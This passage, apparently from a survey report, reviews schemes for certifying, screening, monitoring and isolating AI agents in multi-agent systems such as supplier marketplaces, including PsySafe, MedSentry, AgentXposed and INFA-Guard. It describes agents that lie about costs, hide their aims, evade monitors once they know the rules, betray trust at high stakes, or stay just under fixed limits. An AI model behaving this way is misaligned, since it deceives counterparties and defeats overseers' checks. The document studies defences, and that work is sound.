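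The decay also makes the retesting schedule depend on how close a score was to the threshold. An agent with a lowest score of 0.79 would keep tier 2 for 27 days, compared with eight for the supplier's agent, even if the two handled equally risky orders.

Random audits add a check that agents can't predict. On each day, the chance of an audit is

1 − e^(−μs)

where s is the number of days since the last audit, and μ is larger for higher tiers. With μ = 0.001, the chance is about 1% on day 10 and 3% on day 30. Because these chances add up, about half the agents would face an audit within 37 days. An agent that fails drops at once to the tier its new scores support.

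A change to the agent's architecture or weights also voids its certificate. This rule, as Baxi defines it, would not catch the supplier's added line about $95, because the line doesn't change the model. A random audit might find it weeks later.

#### Delegation and the formal guarantees

An agent can pass a task to another agent only if the second agent is certified for that task. The first agent remains liable, and the system records the handover. A chain of agents has the tier of its lowest-tier member, so the supplier's tier 2 agent couldn't close a tier 3 deal by working through a tier 3 agent. But the rule covers only tasks that agents hand to one another, so it doesn't apply to two sellers that follow each other's price rises. Baxi lists coordinated bidding as an open problem.

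Baxi also offers proofs that the system limits losses and stays safe as it grows. The limit on losses follows directly from the spending limits, but it covers only the penalties written into contracts. If a false stock claim stops the manufacturer's production line, the loss could be much larger than the penalty.

Baxi's proof that admitting a certified agent cannot make the whole system less safe has a gap. Baxi defines the system's safety as the average of the agents' lowest scores, weighted by how much each has at stake, so any newcomer whose lowest score is below that average reduces it. If one agent has 100 units at stake and a lowest score of 0.9, and a second joins with 20 units and a lowest score of 0.5, the average falls from 0.9 to about 0.83.

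Baxi says the proposal still needs a simulation or a pilot. There is little evidence even for choosing the thresholds, since the test of ethical dilemmas covered only seven models.

### Permission for a skill or a deployment

Other schemes permit a narrower activity and judge the agent by its work on that activity. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an agent first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally works alone under monitoring. It moves through these stages separately for each skill, so the supplier's agent might quote prices for standard parts on its own while a person still approves every change to a contract.

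Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. Reviewers group the outputs into batches, and the current rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If there is a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also reach the required score. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if corrections become too frequent or if it encounters cases that differ too much from familiar ones.

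Suppose the manufacturer's staff review batches of 50 draft orders and correct 10, 7, 5 and then 3 of them. The correction rate has fallen from 20% to 6%, so with a limit of 8% the agent qualifies. But an agent that needed no corrections in any batch would stay on trial forever if the formula were taken literally, because its rate can't fall below zero. Requiring the rate to stay low, rather than to fall, would fix this.

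A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional checks to test for this. For instance, the manufacturer could slip draft orders with the wrong quantity into the queue and count how often staff notice.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also attaches trust to skills. Only a person can raise an agent's level, but a program can lower it after a serious decline. The program follows fixed rules instead of using a language model, so an agent can't change the decision by arguing.

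*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial firms tie permission to one deployment of an agent. A deployment is a specific combination of model, software, tools, access rights, environment and responsible owner. Its profile states how independently the agent acts, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. Any critical failure blocks the profile, however good the agent's average performance.

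The profile also records how strong the evidence is. At level 1 the firm describes the agent, at level 2 the firm tests it, and at level 3 an independent assessor tests it. The profile's overall level is the lowest among its four parts. If an assessor has tested the agent's permitted actions but the firm has only described its controls, the profile is level 1.

A profile lasts for a fixed period or until something important changes, rather than decaying gradually as in Baxi. The period is one month in both worked examples. A profile would normally become void if someone added a more serious type of action, removed a critical control, or changed the model or its software in a way that could affect tested behaviour. A supplier can plan around this more easily than around gradual decay, but someone has to notice the change and judge whether it matters.

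A profile would show the manufacturer what a supplier's certificate does not cover. If an agent was tested for quoting prices with a person approving each order, it would have no valid profile for placing orders on its own. Hsu and colleagues published their proposal as a working draft in September 2026 and have not yet piloted it.

### Which schemes have been tried

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) gives the strongest practical example, in which a major cloud provider uses its own agents to repair network faults. The agents begin by advising engineers and can progress to acting alone on approved types of fault. To be promoted, an agent must perform well for a minimum period on several measures, including its success rate and how often people override it. If failures rise for one type of fault, the agent loses autonomy for that type only. If they rise across all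 types, the whole system can return to giving advice.

The agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of those affected customers. These results show that promotion and automatic demotion can work in a live system, but not how much the trust levels contributed. The system also limited how many devices an action could affect and reversed failed repairs, and Malik doesn't compare it with a version without trust levels. The provider could also inspect and control every agent, whereas the manufacturer can't inspect or control a supplier's agents.

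Agents joining from outside have been studied mainly in simulation. In *Holos* (2026), one strong and one weak agent joined a simulated market halfway through. The strong agent's credit rose quickly and it received more work than the others, while the weak agent's credit fell. Credit therefore separated good workers from bad ones without a long probation. But it depended on the quality of delivered work, so an agent that worked well and lied on rare occasions might have risen just as fast.

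A demotion also has to take effect before the agent's next action. Reid and colleagues' purchasing agent checked its limit only once and closed a deal above the new limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving each agent's permissions a version number. If an order is queued under version 41 and a new limit creates version 42, the system rejects the order and the agent must ask again. In Shajari's test with a trading agent and a simulated broker, the system blocked outdated orders before they reached the broker.

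The Digital Apprentice has had a small pilot, which measured the quality of the agent's answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition but did not promote or demote anything. Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme is untested.

None of these schemes uses a personality questionnaire to set permissions. Baxi's ethical dilemmas come closest to a trait test, while the others mostly rely on task results, corrections or checks of the agent's configuration. A few research systems do use personality scores to control access, including MedSentry, which applies a fixed cut-off.

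## Systems that screen agents by personality score and isolate them

PsySafe (2024) is an early attempt to use a personality score as a gate. The idea is that agents with harmful traits are more likely to do harm, so a questionnaire can give a warning before an agent acts. Most of its tests ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its exact results are a poor guide to current models, but later systems adopted its approach.

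### PsySafe's questionnaire and doctor

The questionnaire has 12 statements from a short Dark Triad scale. The agent answers each one "Not me", "Describes me somewhat" or "Definitely me", worth 1, 5 and 9 points, so totals run from 12 to 108. If an agent's total is too high, Zhang and colleagues send the result and the agent's instructions to a "doctor" agent, which rewrites the instructions. The agent retakes the test after each rewrite until it scores below 20.

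The researchers also tried a "police" agent that criticises dangerous replies without using the questionnaire. To test both defences, they made a team of two agents harmful by adding descriptions of harmful traits to the agents' instructions and to the user's request. The team then worked on 60 harmless tasks and 65 harmful ones.

| | No defence | Police agent | Doctor agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks: both agents dangerous in the third round | 45.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
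| Harmless tasks: at least one agent dangerous | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.6% |
| Harmful tasks: both agents dangerous in the third round | 21.5% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Harmful tasks: at least one agent dangerous | 98.4% | 98.4% | 26.2% |

The doctor agent did far better than the police agent, but it also rewrote the instructions that had made the agents harmful. Rewriting every agent's instructions without a questionnaire might have worked just as well. The manufacturer couldn't use the doctor agent's method on a supplier's agent, because it can't see or edit that agent's instructions.

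The threshold of 20 is also very strict, since an agent reaches it by answering "somewhat" to two statements. Across four agent frameworks, teams that nobody had tampered with averaged between 26 and 37 points, so this gate would hold back a typical harmless agent.

Scores and dangerous behaviour correlated at 0.41, higher than most of the correlations between questionnaires and behaviour described earlier. But the instructions that made the agents dangerous also described the kind of traits the questionnaire covers, so they could have raised both the scores and the dangerous behaviour.

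The score was much less useful for comparing models. Seven of ten models scored above 97 after receiving the harmful instructions. The share of harmless tasks in which both agents were dangerous in the third round ranged from 0% for GPT-4 Turbo to 90% for Vicuna 13B, yet a gate based on the score would have treated these two models alike.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents with safe scores sometimes behaved dangerously. In one test, only the user's request contained harmful text. The team given these harmful tasks averaged 32 points, nearly the same as an untouched team's 31. But at least one agent behaved dangerously in 77% of the first team's tasks, compared with 31% of the untouched team's.

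### MedSentry's path from score to isolation

Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *MedSentry*, built a gate that can cut an agent off. Five agents running on GPT-4o play medical specialists and discuss a patient's question. The questions come from a set of 5,000 that invite unsafe advice. In the attack runs, the researchers replace one specialist with an agent instructed to put speed and cost ahead of patient safety and to mislead its colleagues. An enforcement agent then follows four steps:

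1. It asks each agent to rate ten statements, which give a total from 0 to 100. One statement is that bypassing some safety protocols may be necessary in an emergency.
2. It flags any agent that scores above 60.
3. It intercepts the flagged agent's first statement and checks it for unsafe or unethical content.
4. If it finds any, it isolates the agent. Otherwise the agent takes part normally.

A high score alone therefore isn't enough to isolate an agent, which protects harmless agents that do badly on the questionnaire. But an agent that scores 58 never reaches the third step, however harmful its first statement is. The paper's description of the method also mentions checks on later statements, but the enforcement agent's instructions cover only the first one.

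Agreeing with any of the ten statements raises the score, so agreement bias alone could get a model flagged. A careful doctor might also agree with some of the statements, including the one about emergencies.

### Isolation in four topologies

How the enforcement agent isolates an agent depends on the topology.

| Topology | How the group works | How MedSentry isolates an agent | What the group loses |
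|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | Each layer builds on the one before | Removes the agent and passes on a safe placeholder | Later layers work without that specialist's input |
| Shared pool | All agents read and write one common record | Withdraws the right to write and deletes earlier entries | Useful entries disappear along with harmful ones |
| Centralised | Specialists report to a leader, which decides | Drops the agent's messages to the leader but still lets it receive commands | The leader decides without that specialist's report |
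| Decentralised | Agents exchange messages directly | Discards the agent's messages and uses other routes | The group loses one opinion, but the others stay connected |

A shared pool is hard to clean because deleting an entry doesn't undo what other agents have already concluded from it. If a supplier's agent posts a false stock claim to the manufacturer's channel, other suppliers' agents may have changed their prices before the manufacturer deletes the claim. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) also conclude that shared memory and links between agents make damage much harder to undo than in a single-agent system.

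In the experiment, the harmful agent never replaced the leader of the centralised group or an agent in the final layer of the layered group. If it had, cutting its links would also have cut off the agent that produces the group's answer.

### MedSentry's results

An LLM judge scored each discussion from 0 to 90 on nine principles of medical ethics. It scored the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the full replies separately. For the first 100 tokens, one harmful agent lowered the average score by 2.6% in the decentralised group, 3.2% in the layered group, 6.0% in the centralised group and 8.7% in the shared pool. The next table shows the average of the two kinds of score.

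| Topology | No harmful agent | One harmful agent | After isolation | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 82.3 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 67% |
| Layered | 78.1 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 35% |
| Centralised | 75.9 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 70% |
| Shared pool | 76.0 | 69.1 | about 74.2 | 74% |

The paper lists the shared pool's score after isolation as 76.0, the same as its score without a harmful agent. But it also reports that isolation raised the score by 7.4% and left it 2.4% below its original level, and both figures imply about 74.2. The centralised score with a harmful agent may also be about half a point too high, because one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match the scores being averaged.

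The losses were fairly small partly because the agents had only one round of discussion. With three rounds, the harmful agent lowered the centralised group's scores by 17 to 19%, and isolating it recovered most of the loss. Checking for more rounds added almost nothing to the benefit of the first check.

The decentralised group was the most robust but used the most tokens, about 36,600 per discussion compared with about 19,000 for the centralised group.

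### A trait or an instruction

MedSentry limited the damage from an openly harmful agent, but this doesn't show that its questionnaire measured a trait. The harmful agent's instructions were to take shortcuts and sway its colleagues, and the questionnaire has questions about bypassing protocols and persuading other experts. The agent could get a high score just by describing its instructions. A supplier's instruction that "buyers should believe that our costs are at least $95" mentions no trait, so it might not change any of the ten answers.

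Chen and colleagues also don't establish whether the questionnaire helped at all, because they report no trial in which the enforcement agent skipped it and checked every agent's first statement. With five agents, that would mean reading only a few more messages per discussion. If it worked equally well, the questionnaire would mainly let harmful agents with low scores escape the check. The researchers give no false-positive rate either, so a gatekeeper can't tell how many harmless agents the system would flag or isolate.

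In a further trial, the harmful agent had the enforcement agent's rules, so it could hide its aims when it expected a check. This weakened the recovery in all four topologies, most severely in the centralised one. There, isolation had raised the score for the first 100 tokens from 65.4 to 76.3, but it raised the score only from 65.6 to 67.1 when the harmful agent knew the rules. A supplier that learned the manufacturer's rules could prepare its agent in the same way.

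### Agents that hide their aims

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentXposed, a screen for agents that appear cooperative. It uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six traits, including honesty-humility. An LLM judge infers each agent's traits from its messages and scores them from 1 to 10. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, the system asks it follow-up questions based on its earlier replies.

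The researchers tested the screen on teams with one harmful agent. Agents with openly dark instructions, adapted from PsySafe, were easy to find, and the system caught up to 95% of them in centralised teams. It caught only 56 to 78% of the agents that hid their aims, for example by promoting a plausible but inferior answer. The hardest to find were those that wasted the team's time with needless detail.

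In the tests with hidden aims, between 16 and 25% of the agents it flagged were harmless. That share would be higher where harmful agents are rarer than one per team.

The system found fewer of the agents with hidden aims in every topology when it used the Big Five instead of HEXACO. Honesty-humility may therefore be a more useful trait to screen for than agreeableness, although this system judges it from conduct rather than self-reports.

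### Isolation based on messages alone

Other systems check agents' messages for signs of an attack instead of scoring personality. After each round of discussion, G-Safeguard converts every agent's messages into numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network then uses these numbers and the links between agents to estimate the chance that each agent is under attack. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags before the next round.

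Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of their defence, G-Safeguard, by the attack success rate, the share of agents that give wrong or harmful answers. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the rate started at 29%. After three more rounds, it was 46% without the defence and 27.5% with it.

G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of attacks, which a manufacturer may not have. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a system that doesn't need them. It looks for agents that behave abnormally and cuts a suspected agent's links to and from other agents.

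Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly compared personality-based and conduct-based isolation in *INFA-Guard*. They ran the same five tests on their own conduct-based system, on G-Safeguard, and on a version of AgentXposed that removes suspect agents. In the tests, attackers tampered with agents' prompts, tools or memory. The table shows the average attack success rate after three rounds.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3 235B |
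|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| AgentXposed, with removal | 40% | 40% |
| G-Safeguard | 17% | 15% |
| INFA-Guard | 11% | 10% |

The personality-based screen barely helped. On maths questions with GPT-4o-mini, it made things worse, raising the rate from 18% to 36%, perhaps because it removed agents that had the right answer.

The two conduct-based systems had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from examples of similar attacks. Tampering with an agent is also a different problem from a supplier wanting its agent to lie. But the gap is large enough that the manufacturer should try monitoring messages before it invests in a personality screen.

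INFA-Guard also looks for "infected" agents, which were harmless until an attacker persuaded them. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defense stopped only the original attackers than when it also treated the infected agents. A personality test at entry can't find infected agents, because they are still harmless when they take the test.

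Conduct-based detection also comes too late to prevent some harm. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that disconnecting an agent can't recover private data it has already leaked.

Their system therefore estimates how each message would affect the group before delivering it. It blocks suspicious messages from outside, and if someone has altered a message between two agents, it prompts the sender to write the message again. This would help against tampering, but an agent whose supplier told it to lie might repeat the lie.

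### Wrongful isolation and lost work

Judging conduct can also lead a system to isolate harmless agents. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a system that plants fake credentials as bait and cuts off any agent that uses them. One legitimate agent had the correct key but found the bait, used it instead and lost its access. In a multi-agent trial of the same system, every agent had its own signed identity, so cutting off one did not affect the rest. A manufacturer would also need a separate signed identity for each agent if a supplier ran several under one account.

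The base rate also affects how many alerts are correct here. In *StepShield* (2026), an LLM judge caught 95.4% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were correct in a test set where 8.1% of the cases were rogue. If only 2% of cases were rogue, as in the earlier admission example, about 26% of alerts would be correct. At that rate, an alert would justify pausing an order to check it, but not automatically cutting off the supplier.

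Some systems accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer compromised agents. *PropGuard* (2026) instructs an inspecting agent to treat missing a compromised agent as worse than flagging a harmless one. This makes sense for deciding which agents to investigate, but it is riskier for deciding which to isolate, because the group loses the work of every agent it wrongly cuts off.

Removing a harmful agent can also make a team perform worse. Xie and colleagues tested removal on teams where one agent kept promoting inferior answers. Removing suspected agents raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings with knowledge and arithmetic questions, but lowered it on coding tasks in all three topologies they tested. Reminding suspects of their role and task, rather than removing them, raised coding accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that coding teams needed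 the extra agent, even a flawed one.

Shi and colleagues add that isolation disrupts a group most when the suspected agent has a central role. For the manufacturer, this could be the agent of the only supplier of a certain part.

Blocking a single action does less damage than isolating an agent. In *ORBIT* (2026), a monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless tasks, but the agents tried another approach and completed every task. With the same settings, the monitor cut the success rate of compromised agents' attacks by 60 percentage points. The manufacturer could likewise reject a suspicious offer, ask for another, and isolate the agent only if the problem continues.

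### Bringing an agent back

Chen and colleagues describe MedSentry as rehabilitating harmful agents, but its procedure ends by isolating them and has no step for bringing them back. PsySafe lets an agent continue once it passes the questionnaire, which is a weak condition because a supplier can improve the agent's score with a line of instructions.

INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker. It keeps infected agents in the group and uses a language model to remove harmful content from their replies, which gives them a chance to recover as correct information spreads. When Zhou and colleagues left out these repairs, the attack success rate rose to 12.9%, the largest increase from removing any part of the system.

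The manufacturer couldn't replace one supplier's agent with a copy of another's. It could still keep an honest agent that had repeated a false claim, as long as it corrected the claim.

An agent that is completely cut off can't show that it has improved. G-Safeguard cuts only outgoing links, so a suspected agent still receives messages. A gatekeeper could read its replies without delivering them. In the manufacturer's system, however, this would let the agent keep reading other suppliers' offers. It would be safer to test the agent over a private channel with simulated offers.

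The conditions for return should depend on why the agent was isolated. If the manufacturer made a mistake, it should restore access at once. If another agent's message misled the supplier's agent, the supplier could clear the agent's memory and the manufacturer could repeat the situation in the private channel. If the supplier's instructions caused the problem, the supplier should change them and provide a new version record. The agent should then pass the test it failed and return with small orders only. Before any agent returns, the manufacturer should remove any false claims from the shared channel, or the agent may read and repeat them.

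## Who may exclude an agent, on what grounds and with what recourse

Even with a good test and sensible thresholds, the manufacturer needs the authority to act on the results. If it turns away a supplier's agent, the supplier will ask where that authority comes from, which depends on who runs the other agents in the system.

### Three settings

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The last column of this table adds what each setting means for a gatekeeper.

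| Setting | Purchasing example | Basis of trust | Power to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | The manufacturer's own buying, stock and invoicing agents | The organisation knows where each agent came from | It can remove any agent at will |
| Federation with shared rules | Suppliers' agents connected under a standing agreement | The agreement and shared infrastructure vouch for members | It has the powers that the agreement grants |
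| Open network | Unknown sellers' agents that make contact over the internet | Each side verifies the other's claims, or there is no trust | It can refuse to deal with an agent but can't remove it from the network |

When an organisation excludes one of its own agents, no outsider loses business, so the exclusion is an ordinary management decision. The organisation has more power to exclude its own agents than outside ones, but it has less need for their personality scores because it can read and change their instructions.

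A federation's agreement can govern how members configure their agents, settle disputes and divide liability. The members may write these rules together, or a single party such as a marketplace may set them for everyone. A manufacturer that wants to screen agents by personality should put the test, the passing score and the consequences into the agreement before suppliers sign it. Adding the test later changes the terms for suppliers that have already paid to connect.

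A personality gate is weakest on an open network. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems. They warn against inferring trustworthiness from behaviour, because the evidence takes many interactions to gather and a hostile agent can easily manipulate it. An excluded agent may also return under a new name. On Moltbook, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. The manufacturer would do better to limit what any stranger's agent can do, for example by capping the size of its orders.

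A company can enter a less governed setting without noticing. For example, if a manufacturer built its ordering system for human sales staff and a supplier connects an agent to its own account, the system now includes an agent that the manufacturer never agreed to admit.

### Entry conditions for agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes conditions for markets in which agents trade with one another. Under the first, each agent would have an identifier that nobody can forge, and a central directory would link it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. An agent without this link could not enter. The rule would also cover agents that other agents create, so a supplier couldn't avoid it by having its agent launch a second one.

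The market would then track each agent's reputation and quickly block any agent that breached trust. It could revoke the agent's credentials, freeze money deposited on its behalf and flag its whole transaction history for investigation. Agents would also have to meet baseline safety requirements to enter the market and stay in it. They would need to resist attacks, stop when an authorised overseer shuts them down, run inside their own restricted environment and leave a record that others can audit. Each agent would also have to be individually aligned, which roughly means acting as people intend.

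Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose credentials that an agent can carry from one market to another. A marketplace might sign a digital statement that a supplier's agent has completed 200 orders. The agent stores the statement, and a later buyer checks the signature and decides whether to trust that marketplace. Regulators could revoke credentials and remove agents that break the rules, and the law might forbid transactions with unregistered agents.

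Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a narrower certificate that specifies the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They define five levels by the role of the user, who may be a person or another agent. At level 1 the user does the planning and the agent helps on request. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4. At level 5 the user can only watch or switch the agent off.

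To get a certificate, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and a written case that the agent stays within a certain level. The body runs private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or a better case. It could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, though renewal could be quicker after a minor update.

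| Condition | What the gatekeeper learns | Does it measure a disposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to a legal owner | Who is behind the agent | No |
| Reputation and credentials | What the agent has done before | Indirectly, from past conduct |
| Shutdown, containment and audit records | Whether people can stop the agent and trace its actions | Mostly no |
| Resistance to attacks | How the agent responds to manipulation | Partly, for one kind of situation |
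| Individual alignment | Whether the agent tends to act as intended | Yes, but the proposal gives no test or passing score |
| Autonomy certificate | How far the agent acts without its user | Yes, for one narrow tendency |

None of these conditions requires a personality questionnaire. The alignment requirement comes closest to a general test of character and is also the least specified.

Feng and colleagues suggest setting the level on an agent's autonomy certificate by running the agent on tasks without a user, then gradually adding help until it succeeds often enough. The more help it needs, the lower its level. But an agent may need help because it is weak, even if it never asks for any. A careless agent that places bad orders until someone corrects it could receive the same low level as a careful one that asks before acting. Even with an accurate level 4 rating, the manufacturer would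 know only that the agent seeks approval for consequential actions, not whether it lies about costs.

### Acting on a prediction

If the manufacturer refuses an agent because of a trait score, it excludes the agent for something it has not done. There are good reasons to do this. Some losses can't be reversed, and a new agent has no record to judge. A good record can also mislead. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over many deals and defects when the stakes are highest. A gatekeeper that waited for bad conduct would catch this agent only after that defection.

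A supplier can't easily rebut a prediction that its agent will lie. It can show that a claim about stock was true, but it can't prove that the agent won't lie next year. If the agent is honest, its deals during a trial will gradually show that the prediction was wrong, but a manufacturer that refuses the agent never sees that evidence and may keep trusting the test more than it should.

A behavioural test falls between predicting what an agent will do and judging what it has done. An agent that overstates its cost to a test buyer has made a false statement, even though the negotiation was invented. The agent's supplier can read the transcript and argue that the instructions were ambiguous, so the lie is a fairer ground for refusal than a low score on an honesty questionnaire.

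Requiring a bond can reduce the need to predict an agent's behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should deposit a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If a false stock claim earns the supplier $5,000 and the manufacturer detects one such claim in five, the bond must be larger than $25,000 for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. A bond requires no measure of the agent's character, but it favours suppliers with spare cash. It also deters the supplier rather than the agent, so it does little to prevent lies that the supplier neither ordered nor expected.

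### Who chooses the traits

The manufacturer has a reasonable case for choosing the traits, because its production line stops if an agent lies. But it also has a conflict of interest, because agreeable agents reach more deals partly by conceding more. If it admits only suppliers' agents that are agreeable, it may get lower prices from a rule it justifies as a safety measure. The suppliers would prefer firm agents, which harm nobody if they are honest.

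Selecting for agreeableness may also make a group easier to mislead. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive hostile agent lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. They suggest, among other remedies, adding an agent whose role is to disagree. The earlier pilot found no benefit from a disagreeable team member, but its dissenters were told to be hostile.

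To act on these findings, the manufacturer could assign one of its own agents to challenge the group's conclusions, rather than admit rude agents for the sake of diversity. It could judge suppliers' agents on specific acts, such as claiming stock that doesn't exist or ignoring an order to stop. The members of a federation could agree on a list of such acts, which would be easier than agreeing on the ideal temperament and would leave each supplier free to send a blunt negotiator.

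### Secret and published tests

A supplier that knows the exact test can train its agent to pass. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring with hidden and changing measures. They expect agents to stay just below any fixed limit, for example by slowing their transactions to avoid an automatic halt. MedSentry's results support this concern, since isolation helped much less when the harmful agent knew the rules.

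Flaws in a test are also harder to challenge when the test is secret. A supplier that never sees a scenario can't point out that it was unrealistic, and outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeeper treats similar agents alike. Reid and colleagues want the shared agreement to state the standards of conduct, so that organisations can design their agents to meet them and arbitrators can apply them.

Much of the conflict disappears if the gatekeeper publishes the rules and hides the particular questions. The manufacturer could announce that agents must not state false costs, and specify how many test negotiations it will run and how many false statements it will tolerate. It would keep the products, prices and conversations secret. If it refused an agent, it would show the supplier the transcripts that counted against the agent and stop using those scenarios. Each dispute would use up scenarios,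 so the manufacturer would need a steady supply of new ones. If that costs too much, an independent reviewer could inspect the full test in confidence instead.

### One common test or several

With a common test, a supplier could prepare its agent once and show the result to every buyer. Small buyers would also get a better test than they could afford to build. But any mistake in the test would affect every buyer that relied on it.

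Ten hypothetical manufacturers each refuse every agent their test flags. Each test clears 90% of harmless agents and flags 80% of harmful ones. In the first row below, all ten use the same test, which gives the same result for a given agent every time. In the second, they use ten different tests with independent errors.

| | Harmless agents refused everywhere | Harmless agents refused somewhere | Harmful agents admitted everywhere | Harmful agents admitted somewhere |
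|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common test | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Ten independent tests | Almost none | 65% | Almost none | 89% |

Whether the ten systems share one test or each use their own, a harmless agent gets into nine of them on average and a harmful one into two. With a shared test, all the wrongful refusals fall on the same tenth of honest suppliers, which could drive them out of the market. Separate tests spread the refusals among suppliers but let most harmful agents into at least one system.

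In practice, ten tests would be less independent than this, because LLM judges share many of their errors. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

Manufacturers could share a standard of conduct but test agents against it in different ways, using different scenarios, judges from different model families and some human raters. They could also agree that an appeal must use a different method from the test that led to the refusal.

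### A gatekeeper that competes with the applicants

The danger is greater if a dominant marketplace runs the test and also sells through its own agents. It could set a standard that its agents already meet, delay rivals' retests or label hard bargaining unsafe. Reid and colleagues treat a platform's agents as those of another participant, which leaves the platform's role as a judge of its competitors unresolved.

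The best argument for letting the platform exclude agents is that it knows its market and can act quickly. An outside regulator might take weeks to approve a block that should take effect within seconds. Fraud on the platform may also drive customers away, which gives the platform a reason to want accurate tests.

Speed matters much more for temporary blocks than for lasting exclusion. The platform could pause an agent at once and let someone else decide whether it may return. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene. They also discuss licensed private auditors that would compete to certify compliance with public safety goals. Competition could lower prices but also reward the most lenient auditor, so someone would have to check the auditors' certifications against how agents later behave.

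Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes separating the powers to set rules for agents, carry out tasks and judge the results. Ruan's organisation, the NetX Foundation, designed the scheme around its own token and has an interest in the scheme's adoption. A marketplace could apply the same principle without a token by letting its members write the standard, hiring a tester to apply it and sending disputes to an arbitrator that neither the members nor the tester controls.

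Publishing pass rates would also help. If 95% of the platform's own agents passed and only 60% of its rivals' did, that would be a good reason for an outsider to rerun the test without knowing who owned each agent. The gap alone would not prove favouritism, because the platform's agents might be safer.

Testing costs can exclude rivals even when nobody intends it. A large supplier can spread the cost of certification over thousands of orders, while a small one may have only a few. Tomašev and colleagues recommend scaling disclosure duties to company size for this reason. Their *Virtual Agent Economies* also calls for open communication standards, because incompatible systems could create "walled gardens" that agents from other providers can't enter.

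### What exclusion does to the operator

When a supplier's agent is excluded, the supplier loses orders and may also lose the money it spent connecting the agent. If the market freezes its bond, the supplier may be short of cash for other business. A small supplier that sells mainly to this manufacturer could fail because of one mistaken flag.

Tying an agent's identity to a legal owner makes exclusion more effective, since the supplier can't return under a new name. It also makes a mistaken exclusion more damaging, because other buyers may see the revoked credential and refuse the agent without testing it themselves. The manufacturer therefore needs to say whether it is excluding one version of an agent, every agent from that supplier or the supplier itself. A false statement by one badly configured agent would rarely justify excluding the supplier.

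When a credential is revoked, some who rely on it may not find out. Reid and colleagues explain that without a central provider, there is no reliable way to announce the revocation. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents. A correction after a wrongful exclusion could also fail to reach everyone who needs it, so the gatekeeper should send it to every buyer that received the original warning.

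### Notice, reasons, appeal and retesting

For an ordinary refusal, the manufacturer can warn the supplier first and give it time to respond. In an emergency, the manufacturer should block the agent and notify the supplier immediately afterwards. The notice should state what the block covers, when it ends and whom the supplier can contact. Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way for an agent to resume work if an interruption proves unwarranted.

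A reason for excluding an agent is useful if it describes something the agent did. The supplier can investigate "Your agent claimed a cost of $95 in 4 of 100 negotiations in which we had set the cost at $80", but not "Your agent scored 3.1 for honesty". The manufacturer should also attach the transcripts, since an LLM judge's explanation is not a reliable substitute.

An appeal requires records that both sides accept. Reid and colleagues describe a shared log that shows any tampering. Each organisation signs the entries for its own agent, so it can't later deny having made them. The agreement should also name the arbitrator and define what counts as evidence. The supplier should have to prove only that the particular finding was wrong or that its cause is gone, not that its agent has a good character.

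*Virtual Agent Economies* describes three levels of review. Programs monitor the market and flag problems, automated adjudicators place temporary holds and collect evidence, and human experts decide the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. This would keep the workload manageable, but someone has to decide what counts as high-stakes. Refusing a small supplier may seem routine to whoever runs the market and still threaten the supplier's survival. A person should therefore review any lasting exclusion if the agent's operator asks.

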